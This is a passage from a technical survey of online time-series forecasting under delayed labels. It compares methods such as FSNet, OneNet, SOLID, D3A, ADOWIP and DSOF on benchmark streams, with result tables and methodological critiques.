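The first part comes from following a moving target too slowly. The second grows with the delay because the analysis uses gradients taken at the weights that produced each forecast, and the algorithm has updated those weights many times since. The learning rate that balances the two parts rises with the path length and falls like 1/√H, so it is 4.9 times smaller at H = 24 than at H = 1. Since nobody knows V beforehand, Wan and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with learning rates a factor of two apart (ten copies for a stream of 20,000 steps) and weight them by past losses, which also arrive late.

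Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, reach the same dependence on delay without restricting the models to a bounded region. Each missing label adds to their algorithm's penalty for moving the weights. The algorithm holds the weights still and adds up incoming gradients until the sum exceeds the penalty. With a constant delay and H = 24, the sum must exceed 23 times the largest possible single gradient, so the weights can't move until at least 24 labels have arrived.

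The two guarantees grow at the same rate when delays are constant. When delays are irregular, both depend on the average delay, not the longest, so a single batch of meter readings that takes a month to verify weakens both only slightly.

These theorems require losses that are convex in the weights, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A linear corrector on top of a frozen network meets this requirement, but the network itself does not. The constants are also large. On the Electricity test stream, with 19,728 hourly steps and H = 24, Wan and colleagues' guarantee beats the trivial bound of 2GR per step only if the best model travels less than about 12R in more than two years. The theory is more useful for determining whether delay calls for a higher or lower learning rate than for predicting an error.

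### The best learning rate and memory in practice

Fentazi and colleagues report the same trend on real streams, where the best learning rate falls and the best memory lengthens as labels get staler. They measured memory with recursive least squares, which refits a small linear correction each time a label arrives. The method discounts older samples by a constant factor λ per step, which gives an effective memory of 1/(1 − λ) steps. They tried six values of λ, with memories from 100 steps to unlimited. The table lists the memory with the lowest MSE at each delay d. As before, d = 1 is the leaky case.

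| Stream and backbone | d = 1 | d = 24 | d = 48 | d = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, DLinear | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| ETTm1, DLinear | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ETTm1, PatchTST | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weather, DLinear | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weather, PatchTST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Electricity, DLinear | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
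| Electricity, PatchTST | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Traffic, DLinear | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Traffic, PatchTST | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best memory lengthens in eight of the ten rows between d = 1 and d = 24. From d = 24 to d = 96 it lengthens in one row, shortens in two and stays the same in seven, so there is little evidence that it keeps lengthening with delay once the leak is removed. Nearly all of the lengthening therefore coincides with the removal of the leak and may have little to do with the age of the labels.

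The learning rates follow a similar pattern. Fentazi and colleagues tried rates of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for gradient descent on the same small correction. On ETTm1 with PatchTST, the best rate was 0.01 at d = 1 and 0.0001 from d = 24 onwards. With DLinear it fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. On ETTh2, Weather and Traffic, the best rate was the same at every delay, but in most of these cases it was already 0.0001, the smallest they tried, so they could not have detected a further fall. On Electricity, gradient descent diverged at every rate.

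Steady drift cannot explain a preference for slower learning, since it makes the best η rise with the delay. If the level wanders at random in independent steps, the delay should not change the best η. The best guess for today's level is then the best estimate of the level H steps ago, and the delay only adds error that no learning rate can remove.

A level that returns to its mean favours slower learning, because an old deviation has partly or wholly reversed by the time its label arrives. Instability probably doesn't explain the advantage of slower learning in recursive least squares, which compares each old label with the current correction. The longer memories therefore fit data with daily cycles and passing disturbances better than data with lasting trends. On ETTm1, a memory of 100 steps covers about one day, while a memory of 1,000 steps averages over more than ten days and leaves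 little of the daily cycle in the correction.

### What the delay does not hide

These arguments all concern what a forecaster can learn from labels. It can respond without labels to a change that shows in the current lookback window, such as the recalibrated meter's higher readings. In the theory, the path length V measures how far the best weights have to move. When a model's inputs already account for a change, the best weights move less, so late labels do less harm.

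The first evidence of the factory's lost Saturday shift is the low reading on Saturday morning. That reading enters the next input window at once, but this helps only if the model has learned from earlier data what a quiet Saturday morning implies for the afternoon. It is also the first known value in the target of Friday night's forecast, so it can be used to calculate part of that forecast's error. A method that waits for complete labels leaves this error unused until midnight on Saturday, when the day is over. By 9 a.m., however, nine of the 24 hourly errors are already known, and an update could use them to correct the forecast for the rest of the day.

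## Updating on completed forecasts

The methods in this section train on Friday night's forecast only after all 24 of Saturday's values are available. They differ in which completed forecasts they learn from, which weights they change and when they update.

### Gradient descent on the newest complete sample

The baseline, online gradient descent, takes one gradient step on the newest complete sample before each forecast. Zhao and Shen make this update with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so one very large error cannot move the weights in proportion to its size.

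Their main experiment compares this baseline with frozen models on three backbones, all using RevIN. Every update waits the full H steps. The table gives the MSE at H = 24, averaged over three runs.

| Stream | TCN, frozen | TCN, updated | PatchTST, frozen | PatchTST, updated | iTransformer, frozen | iTransformer, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3.156 | 3.223 | 2.880 | 2.092 | 3.605 | 2.637 |
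| ETTm1 | 1.770 | 1.015 | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.603 | 0.468 |
| Weather | 3.301 | 0.868 | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.942 | 0.869 |
| ECL | 57.782 | 6.315 | 4.207 | 4.143 | 4.082 | 4.055 |
| Traffic | 0.569 | 0.452 | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.348 |

Updating helps most where the frozen model is worst. On ECL, the frozen TCN has an error nearly 14 times PatchTST's, and updating removes 89 per cent of it. On Weather, updating removes 74 per cent of TCN's error. On Traffic, updating removes 0.5 per cent of PatchTST's error. Across all five streams and the horizons 24, 48 and 96, updating lowers PatchTST's MSE by about 8 per cent on average.

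TCN's failure on ECL does not look like ordinary forecasting error, because its MSE hardly changes with the horizon (57.8 at H = 24 and 58.7 at H = 96). The square root of the MSE is also more than 11 times the mean absolute error of 0.659, so a small number of huge misses must account for most of the MSE. Updating lowers the mean absolute error by 39 per cent, which is a large reduction but far less than the 89 per cent reduction in MSE.

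The network's design probably explains many of those misses, because TCN's filters mix all 321 clients' loads. The appendix to *OneNet* compares a frozen TCN of this kind with one that processes each client separately. On ECL at H = 24, the MSE is 546 with mixing and 48.7 without it.

In all 15 combinations of stream and horizon, a frozen PatchTST has a lower MSE than a TCN updated with any of the feedback-only methods that Zhao and Shen tested. Part of this advantage comes from PatchTST's longer input, which is 512 past values compared with 60 for TCN. Even so, anyone running a TCN would gain more from switching to PatchTST than from choosing among the update rules below.

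On ETTh2, the gains shrink as the horizon grows, as expected if older labels are less useful. Updating lowers PatchTST's error by 27, 16 and 7 per cent at H = 24, 48 and 96, and iTransformer's by 27, 17 and 5 per cent. On Weather and ECL, PatchTST's gains grow with the horizon, but only from about 1.5 to 4 per cent.

### FSNet: adjusting each layer from its recent gradients

A deep network adapts slowly when each update is one small gradient step on one noisy sample. FSNet, a convolutional forecaster from Pham and colleagues, keeps the TCN backbone and gradient updates but adds two components to each layer that are meant to speed up adaptation.

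The adapter works from a running average of the layer's gradients. After each update, with g as the layer's newest gradient, the average ĝ becomes

ĝ ← γĝ + (1 − γ)g

where γ is usually 0.9. A small network cuts ĝ into equal chunks and converts them into two short lists of multipliers, α and β. FSNet multiplies the layer's filter weights by α and its outputs by β. If recent gradients have kept pushing a filter in one direction, the adapter can learn to rescale that filter at once instead of waiting for many small steps to add up.

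The other component is a memory for situations that recur. Each layer stores 32 rows, each holding a past setting of the multipliers. FSNet also keeps a faster running average of the gradients (coefficient 0.3) and compares its direction with that of ĝ. If the two point in nearly opposite directions (cosine below −0.75), FSNet treats this as a sign of a substantial change. It finds the two stored rows that best match the current multipliers and blends them in, weighting the current setting 75 per cent and the retrieved one 25 per cent. It then writes the current setting back into the matching rows.

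The adapter and the memory both respond only to gradients. When the model updates on completed forecasts, the newest gradient comes from a forecast issued H steps ago. Averaging the gradients with γ = 0.9 adds nine steps to their average age. At H = 24 on an hourly stream, the adapter therefore reacts to errors from forecasts issued, on average, about 33 hours earlier. The memory also reacts late, because a returning pattern can trigger a read only after its errors have arrived.

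### OneNet: weighting two forecasters by their past errors

OneNet runs two networks side by side. One treats each channel separately and the other models relations between channels. Both learn by gradient descent, and OneNet combines their forecasts with a pair of weights for each channel. After each round, forecaster i's weight changes according to its squared error ℓ_i:

w_i ← w_i · exp(−η ℓ_i) / Z

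where Z makes the weights add up to 1. With the usual η = 0.01, a forecaster whose accumulated squared error is 100 lower than the other's ends up with 73 per cent of the weight. This is slow, so OneNet adds a fast correction. A small extra network learns an adjustment to the weights by minimising the squared error of the combined forecast.

The appendix also analyses a simpler remedy, resetting the weights to equal values every K steps. Resetting improves the guarantee over short stretches but worsens it over the whole stream, where regret can grow like T^(2/3) instead of √T. These proofs assume each loss arrives before the next round, so they do not cover forecasting with H > 1 at every step.

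OneNet's test under delayed feedback updates the models once every H steps, on four streams with horizons H of 1, 24 and 48. The average MSE is 4.736 for a plain TCN with online updates, 4.919 for FSNet and 1.883 for OneNet, so FSNet's extra components made the average slightly worse than simple updating. On ECL at H = 48, FSNet's error is 27.2, compared with 24.2 for TCN and 6.2 for OneNet. ETTh2 and ECL contribute 97 per cent of FSNet's total, so the averages show little about the other two streams.

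A separate table in that appendix includes a stronger baseline, a frozen PatchTST, which averages 1.619 over the same streams and horizons. It beats OneNet on ECL and on ETTh2 at H = 48, while OneNet does better on ETTm1 and on WTH, a stream of hourly American weather readings. The comparison is rough because the two tables may not average over the same forecast origins, but it gives little reason to think that a TCN ensemble with delayed updates is better than a good network that is never updated.

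### SOLID: training on similar past windows

On ETTm1 with H = 24, the newest complete sample is six hours old and comes from a different part of the day. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, proposed a method called SOLID that looks further back for a better match. Before each forecast it takes these steps:

1. It collects past samples from a recent stretch of the stream, and admits only those with complete targets, so nothing leaks.
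2. It keeps the samples at a similar point in the main cycle. A Fourier transform of the training data, which measures the strength of each repeating frequency, gives the length of that cycle.
3. Among these, it picks the samples whose lookback windows are closest to the current one in Euclidean distance.
4. It trains the network's last layer on the chosen samples for one pass, leaves the other layers alone, and issues the forecast.

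SOLID then discards the changes and starts the next forecast from the pre-trained weights, so a bad update can't damage later forecasts, but useful learning doesn't accumulate either.

Similarity should matter because, in the linear model from the first section, an update on an old sample shifts the new forecast in proportion to how closely the two windows match. Updating on an error from an unrelated window barely changes the forecast, or changes it in an unhelpful way.

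Chen and colleagues justify the light retuning with a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the data fall into K contexts, such as weekdays and weekends, each with its own best set of d weights. One shared linear model is biased wherever the contexts differ, but its estimation error, summed over all samples, is only σ²d, where σ² is the noise variance. K separate models avoid this bias, but their total estimation error is Kσ²d because each is fitted to less data. With two contexts, n samples in each and standardised, uncorrelated inputs, their formulas imply that separate models have lower total error only if the squared distance between the two sets of weights exceeds 2σ²d/n. For 96 weights, that threshold is 1.92σ² with 100 samples per context and 0.19σ² with 1,000. Starting from the shared model and training briefly on similar samples is a compromise between shared and separate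 models.

SOLID would only partly handle the factory's lost Saturday shift. A Friday window looks the same before and after the change, so the similarity search can return old Fridays that preceded busy Saturdays. Limiting the search to recent weeks excludes those old Fridays but leaves few Fridays to train on.

In the original tests, the training period covers 60 or 70 per cent of each stream. On electricity data at H = 96, SOLID lowers the MSE of Informer, an early Transformer forecaster, from 0.321 to 0.245, and that of PatchTST from 0.134 to 0.132. On Traffic, PatchTST improves by an average of 0.3 per cent over four horizons. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences between contexts reduce the accuracy of weaker models more, and report that retuning only the last layer worked better than retuning the whole network.

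Zhao and Shen, however, found that the original did worse on their streams than their variant, SOLID++, which keeps the updated weights from one forecast to the next and trains all of them. They pre-train on a fifth of each stream and the online phase is long, so the deeper layers probably had more left to learn than in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### How these methods compare under the same delay

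The next table, from Zhao and Shen's results, gives the change in MSE at H = 24 relative to the same backbone kept frozen. FSNet exists only for TCN. For OneNet, Zhao and Shen paired each backbone with an FSNet.

| Stream and backbone | Gradient descent | FSNet | OneNet | SOLID++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, TCN | +2% | −2% | −6% | +2% |
| ETTm1, TCN | −43% | −57% | −25% | −62% |
| Weather, TCN | −74% | −73% | −74% | −74% |
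| ECL, TCN | −89% | −89% | −83% | −90% |
| Traffic, TCN | −21% | −20% | −19% | −27% |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | −27% | – | −6% | −8% |
| ETTm1, PatchTST | −17% | – | +24% | −19% |
| Weather, PatchTST | −1% | – | +10% | −1% |
| ECL, PatchTST | −2% | – | −2% | −1% |
| Traffic, PatchTST | −1% | – | −5% | −1% |

The choice of update method hardly matters on Weather with TCN. FSNet beats plain gradient descent in 10 of the 15 combinations of stream and horizon, but by more than 5 per cent only on ETTm1. On ECL, FSNet is about 15 per cent worse at H = 48 and 14 per cent worse at H = 96.

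SOLID++ gives the most consistent improvement on TCN, where it beats gradient descent in 14 of 15 cases. Its advantage on ETTm1 is 34 per cent at H = 24 and 24 per cent at H = 96. At H = 96 the newest complete sample comes from the same time of day as the forecast, so the smaller advantage fits the idea that matching the daily cycle is part of the benefit. SOLID++ also trains on several samples per forecast, and this extra training may explain some of its advantage.

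With PatchTST, SOLID++ beats gradient descent in five cases, ties in two and loses in eight. It trails by the most on ETTh2, where gradient descent on the newest sample gains 27 per cent and SOLID++ gains only 8. On that stream, how recent a sample is may matter more than how closely it resembles the current input.

OneNet's results vary most. It is the best of these methods for PatchTST on Traffic, but on Weather it does worse than a frozen PatchTST at every horizon. OneNet had a large lead over FSNet in its own delayed test, but here FSNet has the lower error in 11 of 15 cases. Zhao and Shen let both methods use RevIN, which may have fixed the weakness in FSNet that OneNet's separate-channel network compensated for.

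### Patterns that return

A single network updated on its latest errors overwrites what it learned earlier, so it may have to relearn winter patterns every year. To avoid this, FSNet saves past multipliers in a memory. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stores whole networks instead.

The method stores the mean and standard deviation of the inputs each network in the pool has handled. When a new lookback window arrives, the method computes the same two numbers for the window and selects the network whose numbers are closest. If the window's mean lies more than three standard deviations from that network's mean, the method adds a copy of the network to the pool and uses the copy for the new conditions. Once the true values arrive, the method trains only the selected network on them, but skips the update if the values appear to come from a different regime. It deletes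 a network after a long idle period.

Choosing a network requires no labels, so the pool can react immediately when the series returns to a familiar level. But it distinguishes regimes only by the level and spread of the inputs. After the factory drops its Saturday shift, the Friday window has the same mean as before, and the pool still selects the same network.

The default deletion rule can also remove a network before a slow cycle repeats. It deletes a network when its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made. A network used only for one three-month summer would be deleted after at most four and a half idle months, well before the next summer. Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher limit for annual patterns.

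They tested the pool on eight single-channel series, with a lookback of 60 and one forecast every H steps, and averaged the results for H = 30 and H = 60. Against the earlier online methods, the plain TCN did surprisingly well:

| Series | Plain TCN | FSNet | OneNet | TCN with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECL | 0.344 | 0.843 | 0.425 | 0.309 |
| ETTh1 | 0.463 | 0.470 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| ETTh2 | 3.166 | 4.072 | 3.402 | 2.804 |
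| ETTm1 | 0.981 | 1.562 | 1.093 | 0.801 |
| ETTm2 | 0.271 | 0.347 | 0.285 | 0.264 |
| Exchange | 0.542 | 3.486 | 1.130 | 0.412 |
| Traffic | 0.691 | 1.466 | 0.673 | 0.691 |
| WTH | 0.376 | 0.743 | 0.414 | 0.382 |

FSNet is worse than the plain TCN on all eight series, and OneNet is worse on six. Experience replay, which mixes stored old samples into each update, is worse on seven. The plain TCN apparently trains on completed forecasts in the same way as the pool, because their results match exactly on Traffic, where the pool never grew beyond one network. The table therefore shows that simple updating beats the more elaborate methods on most series, but it doesn't include a frozen model for comparison.

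Some features of this test put the older methods at a disadvantage. The data has only one channel, so OneNet's cross-channel network has no relationships between channels to model. On hourly data with H = 30, each new training sample also starts six hours later in the day than the one before it, which should hurt a method that reacts strongly to the latest error. These results add to the evidence against FSNet under delay, but they are weaker evidence about OneNet on streams with many channels.

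The pool lowers the error in 47 of 56 combinations of series and backbone, by 3.5 per cent on average. The biggest gain is 24 per cent, for TCN on Exchange, a series of daily currency rates. The pool changes nothing on Traffic with any backbone, and it makes TCN slightly worse on WTH. Blending the forecasts of several networks lowers the error on Traffic by 8 per cent compared with choosing the nearest network. The backbone again matters more than the adaptation, since SegRNN, a recurrent network, has an error of 0.295 on Exchange without the pool, while TCN has an error of 0.412 with it. TimesFM 2.5, a frozen general-purpose forecaster, has a lower error on ETTh2 (2.237) than every network with a pool.

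### Retuning when the errors rise

A learning rate high enough to follow a sudden change will also fit noise the rest of the time. To avoid this tradeoff, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose D3A (drift detection and adaptation) in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*. D3A makes small updates on every completed forecast and retrains the whole network when the errors rise.

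D3A keeps a list B of all losses since its last reset and a memory of the latest l_w samples. At each step it compares the average loss over the latest l_w samples, μ̃, with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the whole list:

z = (μ̃ − μ) / (σ / √|B|)

where |B| is the number of losses in the list. If z exceeds a threshold, or if a fixed number of steps has passed, D3A retrains fully on the memory and empties the list. To limit forgetting, it also trains on a larger set of older samples with random noise added to their inputs.

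The test raises false alarms much more often than intended. The average of l_w losses fluctuates by about σ/√l_w, but the formula divides by the smaller σ/√|B|. With a window of 100 losses, a list of 2,500 and no drift, z has a standard deviation of 4.9 even if the losses are independent. A threshold of 1.64, the usual choice for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would then raise an alarm at more than a third of the steps. Neighbouring forecasts share most of their target values, so their losses are correlated, which makes false alarms even more likely. Part of D3A's benefit may therefore come from frequent retraining, whether or not the data have changed.

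Zhang and colleagues use a linear model to justify adding noise to the inputs. The noise acts like a penalty on large weights, and in their analysis it makes the old data's correlations more like those of the new data. They assume that the new data's features are nearly uncorrelated, but neighbouring hours in a lookback window are usually strongly correlated, so the analysis is weak evidence for why the noise helps.

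The main D3A results inherit the leaky protocol, but the paper also reports a test with delayed feedback. In that test, adding D3A lowered the average MSE by 32 per cent for TCN, 33.1 per cent for FSNet and 22.2 per cent for OneNet. Each baseline is the same method updated online without D3A, so the percentages do not show an advantage over a frozen model.

An average gain across several streams can come mostly from one of them. In the leaky test, D3A cuts TCN's average error over six streams from 1.831 to 1.034, and about 93 per cent of that reduction comes from ECL. On WTH, D3A makes TCN slightly worse at H = 24 and H = 48, even with the leak. If the delayed averages are similarly uneven, they mostly reflect D3A's effect on one stream.

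Delayed feedback also slows drift detection. When conditions change, the loss for the first affected forecast is complete only H steps after the forecast is issued, and the new losses must then outweigh the old ones in the detector's window before it raises an alarm. With H = 96 on hourly data, a forecast's loss takes four days to complete, so a three-day change would end before D3A had a complete loss from any forecast issued after the change began.

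### Spending a limited number of updates

Chen and colleagues' detector estimates beforehand whether adaptation is likely to help a given model. It measures how much the model's training errors depend on the point in the cycle. If the errors have the same distribution at every hour of the day, the score is near zero and SOLID has little to correct. For 50 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, a single cut-off correctly predicted whether SOLID would lower the mean absolute error by more than 1 per cent. If they chose the cut-off on the same 56 cases, it will do less well on new ones. The check takes very little computation, however, because it needs only the training data.

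*Adapt Only When It Pays* (Wang, 2026) describes ADOWIP, a method that keeps the main forecaster frozen and trains a small adapter to add a correction to its output. A sealed queue releases each label only when it is due. The number of adapter updates is limited, so ADOWIP selects which of the released errors to use for them.

It decides by the cost of the error to whoever uses the forecast. Suppose a grid operator reserves capacity according to the forecast, and a missing megawatt costs four times as much as a surplus one. Forecasts that are 50 megawatts too low and 50 too high have the same squared error, but the first costs 200 units and the second 50. After the label arrives, ADOWIP computes this decision loss d and the squared error m, and scores the event as

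s = d − ρm

The method updates if the score s exceeds both a chosen quantile of earlier scores and a minimum tied to the resources the update uses, and if budget remains. The basic version sets ρ to 0. A cautious version sets it to 4, so a very large forecast error lowers the priority, on the view that training on it could destabilise the adapter. D3A instead retrains hardest when forecast errors are largest.

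Wang compared ADOWIP with schedules that make the same number of updates at other times, such as at fixed intervals or after signs of drift. In capacity-planning tasks built from four electricity transformer datasets, ADOWIP had a lower decision loss on all 20 held-out stretches in each of the 12 comparisons. It also had a lower decision loss on all 20 stretches of hourly bike-rental demand, with forecasts one, three and six hours ahead, but its squared error there was higher than that of the schedules it beat. An operator who cares about shortages may accept the higher squared error.

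A year of data from 48 bike-sharing stations in Washington gives less support to the idea behind the method. With a budget of 53 updates, ADOWIP beat regular updating on 18 of 20 held-out stretches. But a version that ranked events by ordinary forecast error did slightly better on the calibration data and beat regular updating by a slightly larger margin on the held-out stretches (0.0043 against 0.0036 in decision loss). For these stations, the size of the forecast error was at least as good a guide to which updates to make.

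Results were mixed on tasks that involve raising an alarm when a value crosses a threshold. Of 24 comparisons on these and similar tasks, eight failed the stricter of Wang's significance tests. On financial data, existing models without ADOWIP did better. Wang also tried simulating each update first to estimate its value, but this did worse than the simple score once the simulations counted against the budget.

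These main comparisons are all between ways of allocating the same update budget. They give some guidance on rationing updates when decision costs are lopsided, but do not test whether updating is better than leaving the forecaster frozen.

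## Learning from partial labels and the model's own predictions

By 9 a.m. on the factory's first quiet Saturday, nine of the 24 errors in Friday night's forecast are known. The methods in this section use such errors by training on incomplete targets, and they differ mainly in how they treat the missing hours.

### Scoring only the known hours

The simplest approach is to take a gradient step on the error over the hours that have already happened. In the linear forecaster, each future hour has its own row of weights, so the 1 a.m. error of a forecast issued at midnight changes only the row that predicts one hour ahead. The label for the row that predicts 24 hours ahead arrives a day later. The row for j steps ahead is therefore corrected j steps late, whereas waiting for complete targets makes every correction H steps late.

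For the steadily moving level discussed earlier, a learner that tracks perfectly then lags by δj at position j instead of δH. With H = 24, the average squared lag falls by 65 per cent, from 576δ² to 204δ². The reduction is largest for the next few hours, which are usually the easiest to forecast, and falls to zero at the end of the horizon.

On real streams, Zhao and Shen updated each model on the newest complete sample together with the H − 1 incomplete ones, each scored on its known part. On ETTm1 at H = 24, the extra samples left PatchTST's MSE at 0.455 and lowered iTransformer's from 0.468 to 0.459. They call the improvement insignificant, and each update needs up to H times the memory or computing time. For the two largest streams, ECL and Traffic, the updates no longer fitted on their graphics cards.

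Neural networks have a further difficulty because the forecasts for different hours share most of the network's weights. An update that corrects the next three hours also changes the forecasts for the other 21, which have no labels yet. *STEPS* (2026), which corrects a frozen model using a few newly observed values, reports that three known points can improve forecasts for nearby steps while those for distant steps drift away.

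A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used in place of a target value that hasn't been observed yet. TAFAS, which corrects frozen models and is covered in a later section, also trains on partly observed targets.

### How DSOF makes an update

DSOF, the dual-stream method of Lau and colleagues, uses two networks. The teacher is an ordinary backbone such as DLinear or PatchTST, and it makes a coarse forecast. The student is a small network with three layers and 16 hidden units. It reads the lookback window together with the teacher's forecast and outputs a correction, so the final forecast is

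Ŷ_t = T(X_t) + S(X_t, T(X_t))

where T is the teacher and S the student.

Each new observation triggers two updates. The slow stream waits for complete targets, then trains both networks on 32 samples drawn at random from a buffer of the most recent complete samples. This is a form of experience replay, which usually stores a varied sample of the past to prevent forgetting. Lau and colleagues instead want the model to adapt to recent data, so they discard the oldest sample whenever the buffer is full. Errors fell quickly as they enlarged the buffer to about 300 samples and hardly changed after that.

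The fast stream trains only the student, on the forecast issued one step ago. Its target consists of the value that has just arrived, followed by the teacher's newer forecast for the remaining H − 1 steps. With ŷ_j as the old forecast at position j and ỹ_j as this mixed target, the loss is

(1/H) · Σ γ^(j−1) · (ŷ_j − ỹ_j)², summed over j = 1 to H

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to positions further ahead, where the teacher's forecast is less certain.

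For example, let H = 4 and γ = 0.9, and suppose v_10 has just arrived. At t = 9 the two networks forecast v_10 to v_13. The teacher now reads the window ending in v_10 and forecasts v_11 to v_14. Its forecasts of v_11 to v_13 complete the target. The loads are in megawatts.

| Value | Forecast from t = 9 | Target at t = 10 | Error | Weight | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_10 | 500 | 510 (observed) | −10 | 1 | 100.0 |
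| v_11 | 504 | 509 (teacher) | −5 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| v_12 | 508 | 512 (teacher) | −4 | 0.81 | 13.0 |
| v_13 | 506 | 509 (teacher) | −3 | 0.729 | 6.6 |

The last column sums to 142, so the loss is 142/4 = 35.5. The gradient pushes the student's outputs up at all four positions, in proportion to weight times error (10, 4.5, 3.2 and 2.2). The updated student and the teacher then forecast v_11 to v_14, and the cycle repeats when v_11 arrives. This follows the leak-free protocol because the target uses no data from after t = 10.

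The observed value gets less weight at longer horizons. With γ = 0.9 and H = 24, it gets 11 per cent of the total weight and the teacher's forecasts get the rest.

Lau and colleagues took the idea from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method. An agent estimates its total future reward, then corrects the estimate after one step using the reward it just received plus a newer estimate of the remaining reward. They acknowledge that the parallel is loose, because an agent's actions affect what happens next, while a load forecast does not change the load.

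By default the fast stream uses one true value per update, so at 9 a.m. on Saturday it hasn't yet used all nine known errors of the midnight forecast together. Lau and colleagues also tried targets with more true values, which means training on older forecasts. With H = 48 and DLinear, targets with few true values worked best, so having a recent input window seems to matter more than having many known values. Training on several targets at once (with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on true values) lowered the error in 15 of 18 combinations of stream, backbone and horizon. The three exceptions were all at H = 24.

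### When a newer forecast is no better

*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design for mobile-phone traffic, where one city can have 10,000 series. The model trains immediately on a fast buffer, which holds targets that are only partly known, with the model's newer forecast filling in the rest. It also trains on a slow buffer of older, complete targets. The slow updates can run on a copy of the model on another processor, so they don't delay the next forecast. The model also keeps updating through the validation period, so there is no gap in its training data before testing starts.

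Instead of using a teacher and student, Act-Now assumes that a forecast made from recent inputs is better than one made for the same hours from older inputs. Liang and colleagues state this as a proposition but do not prove it.

The assumption holds on average for a forecaster that already uses its inputs as well as possible, because extra information can't raise its expected squared error. Its revisions are also unpredictable. If the operator could expect tomorrow's forecast for Sunday noon to be higher than today's, today's forecast should already be higher. Matching the newer forecast therefore adds no bias, and this pseudo-label can be a much less noisy target than the true value. In the random walk from earlier, the expected squared distance from the current forecast is 24 for the value 24 steps ahead, but only 1 for the forecast of that value made one step later.

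This argument fails after an abrupt change, because the forecaster no longer uses its inputs well. Suppose the quiet Saturday runs 100 megawatts below the forecast at every hour. When the first low reading arrives at 1 a.m., the teacher's window contains 95 ordinary values and one low one, so the teacher probably forecasts the rest of the day almost as before. Its pseudo-labels for the other 23 hours then agree with the old forecast, and the loss counts those errors as zero although each is really 100 megawatts. In the linear forecaster, these hours receive no correction. In a network with shared weights the effect is worse, because fitting the 23 false zeros counteracts any correction that would have spread from the first hour to the rest of the day.

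Zhao and Shen object that in both DSOF and Act-Now, drift also affects the model that produces the pseudo-labels. A faulty meter reading can instead make the newer forecast worse than the older one, and the fast update then teaches the model to imitate the newer one. Lau and colleagues name noise and anomalies as the main risk of training on partial targets, and they rely on the slow stream to limit the damage.

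The fast stream is more useful when the low readings do change the teacher's forecast. Lau and colleagues show a stretch of ETTh2 with a sudden shift around step 4,300, where a model trained only with the fast stream adjusts sooner than one trained only by replay. In another stretch, which has a regular cycle, forecasts from the model trained only with the fast stream vary widely between random seeds. They chose both stretches as illustrations, so neither shows how often the fast stream helps.

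*Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from bad pseudo-labels. The task is to predict a viewer's total watch time over several days. The base model trains only on complete totals. Each day, a temporary copy also trains on pseudo-labels for recent viewers and serves the predictions, so the pseudo-labels don't affect the base model. The pseudo-labels also come from a better source, a separate model that estimates the final total from the watch time observed so far. A load forecaster could similarly learn from past days to estimate the last 15 hours of a day from the first nine.

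### What DSOF achieved in its own tests

Lau and colleagues tested DSOF on six streams with seven backbones and horizons of 1, 24 and 48, averaging over five random seeds. They trained each backbone on the first part of the stream and compared the frozen version with the same network under DSOF. DSOF had the lower MSE in 118 of the 126 combinations, tied in two and lost in six. Three of the losses came from iTransformer on ECL, where the frozen network had MSEs of 1.976, 4.119 and 4.936 at the three horizons, lower than DSOF achieved with any backbone.

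They also compared DSOF on ECL, ETTh2 and Traffic with delayed gradient descent and with continual-learning methods, including DER++, which replays stored samples together with the network's earlier outputs for them. The table gives some of the MSEs.

| Stream, backbone and horizon | Frozen | Delayed gradient | DER++ | DSOF without student | DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECL, DLinear, 24 | 14.705 | 9.954 | 5.369 | 4.759 | 4.737 |
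| ECL, DLinear, 48 | 26.795 | about 10 | 7.339 | 6.250 | 6.181 |
| ECL, PatchTST, 24 | 16.594 | 9.453 | 6.846 | 5.253 | 5.169 |
| ECL, PatchTST, 48 | 16.943 | 8.607 | 8.025 | 6.427 | 6.665 |
| ETTh2, DLinear, 24 | 2.269 | 3.038 | 1.986 | 1.694 | 1.701 |
| ETTh2, DLinear, 48 | 3.389 | 6.251 | 3.168 | 3.015 | 3.082 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST, 24 | 5.213 | 2.759 | 2.163 | 1.838 | 1.925 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST, 48 | 6.566 | 5.721 | 5.849 | 3.568 | 4.473 |

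The delayed-gradient baseline is weak. On Traffic at H = 1, its average error is about 10¹⁵ with DLinear and 10¹⁸ with FSNet. Late labels can't explain these errors, because a one-step forecast has only the single step of delay that every online learner faces. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Fentazi and colleagues trained a small correction by gradient descent, and on one stream every run of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 or more diverged, even at a delay of one step. Adam stayed stable at 0.01. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed DSOF's lead considerably.

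DSOF also does more training than delayed gradient descent, using a replay batch of 32 samples for each new observation instead of one sample. With DLinear on ECL, an update takes 31 milliseconds, compared with 6 for delayed gradient descent.

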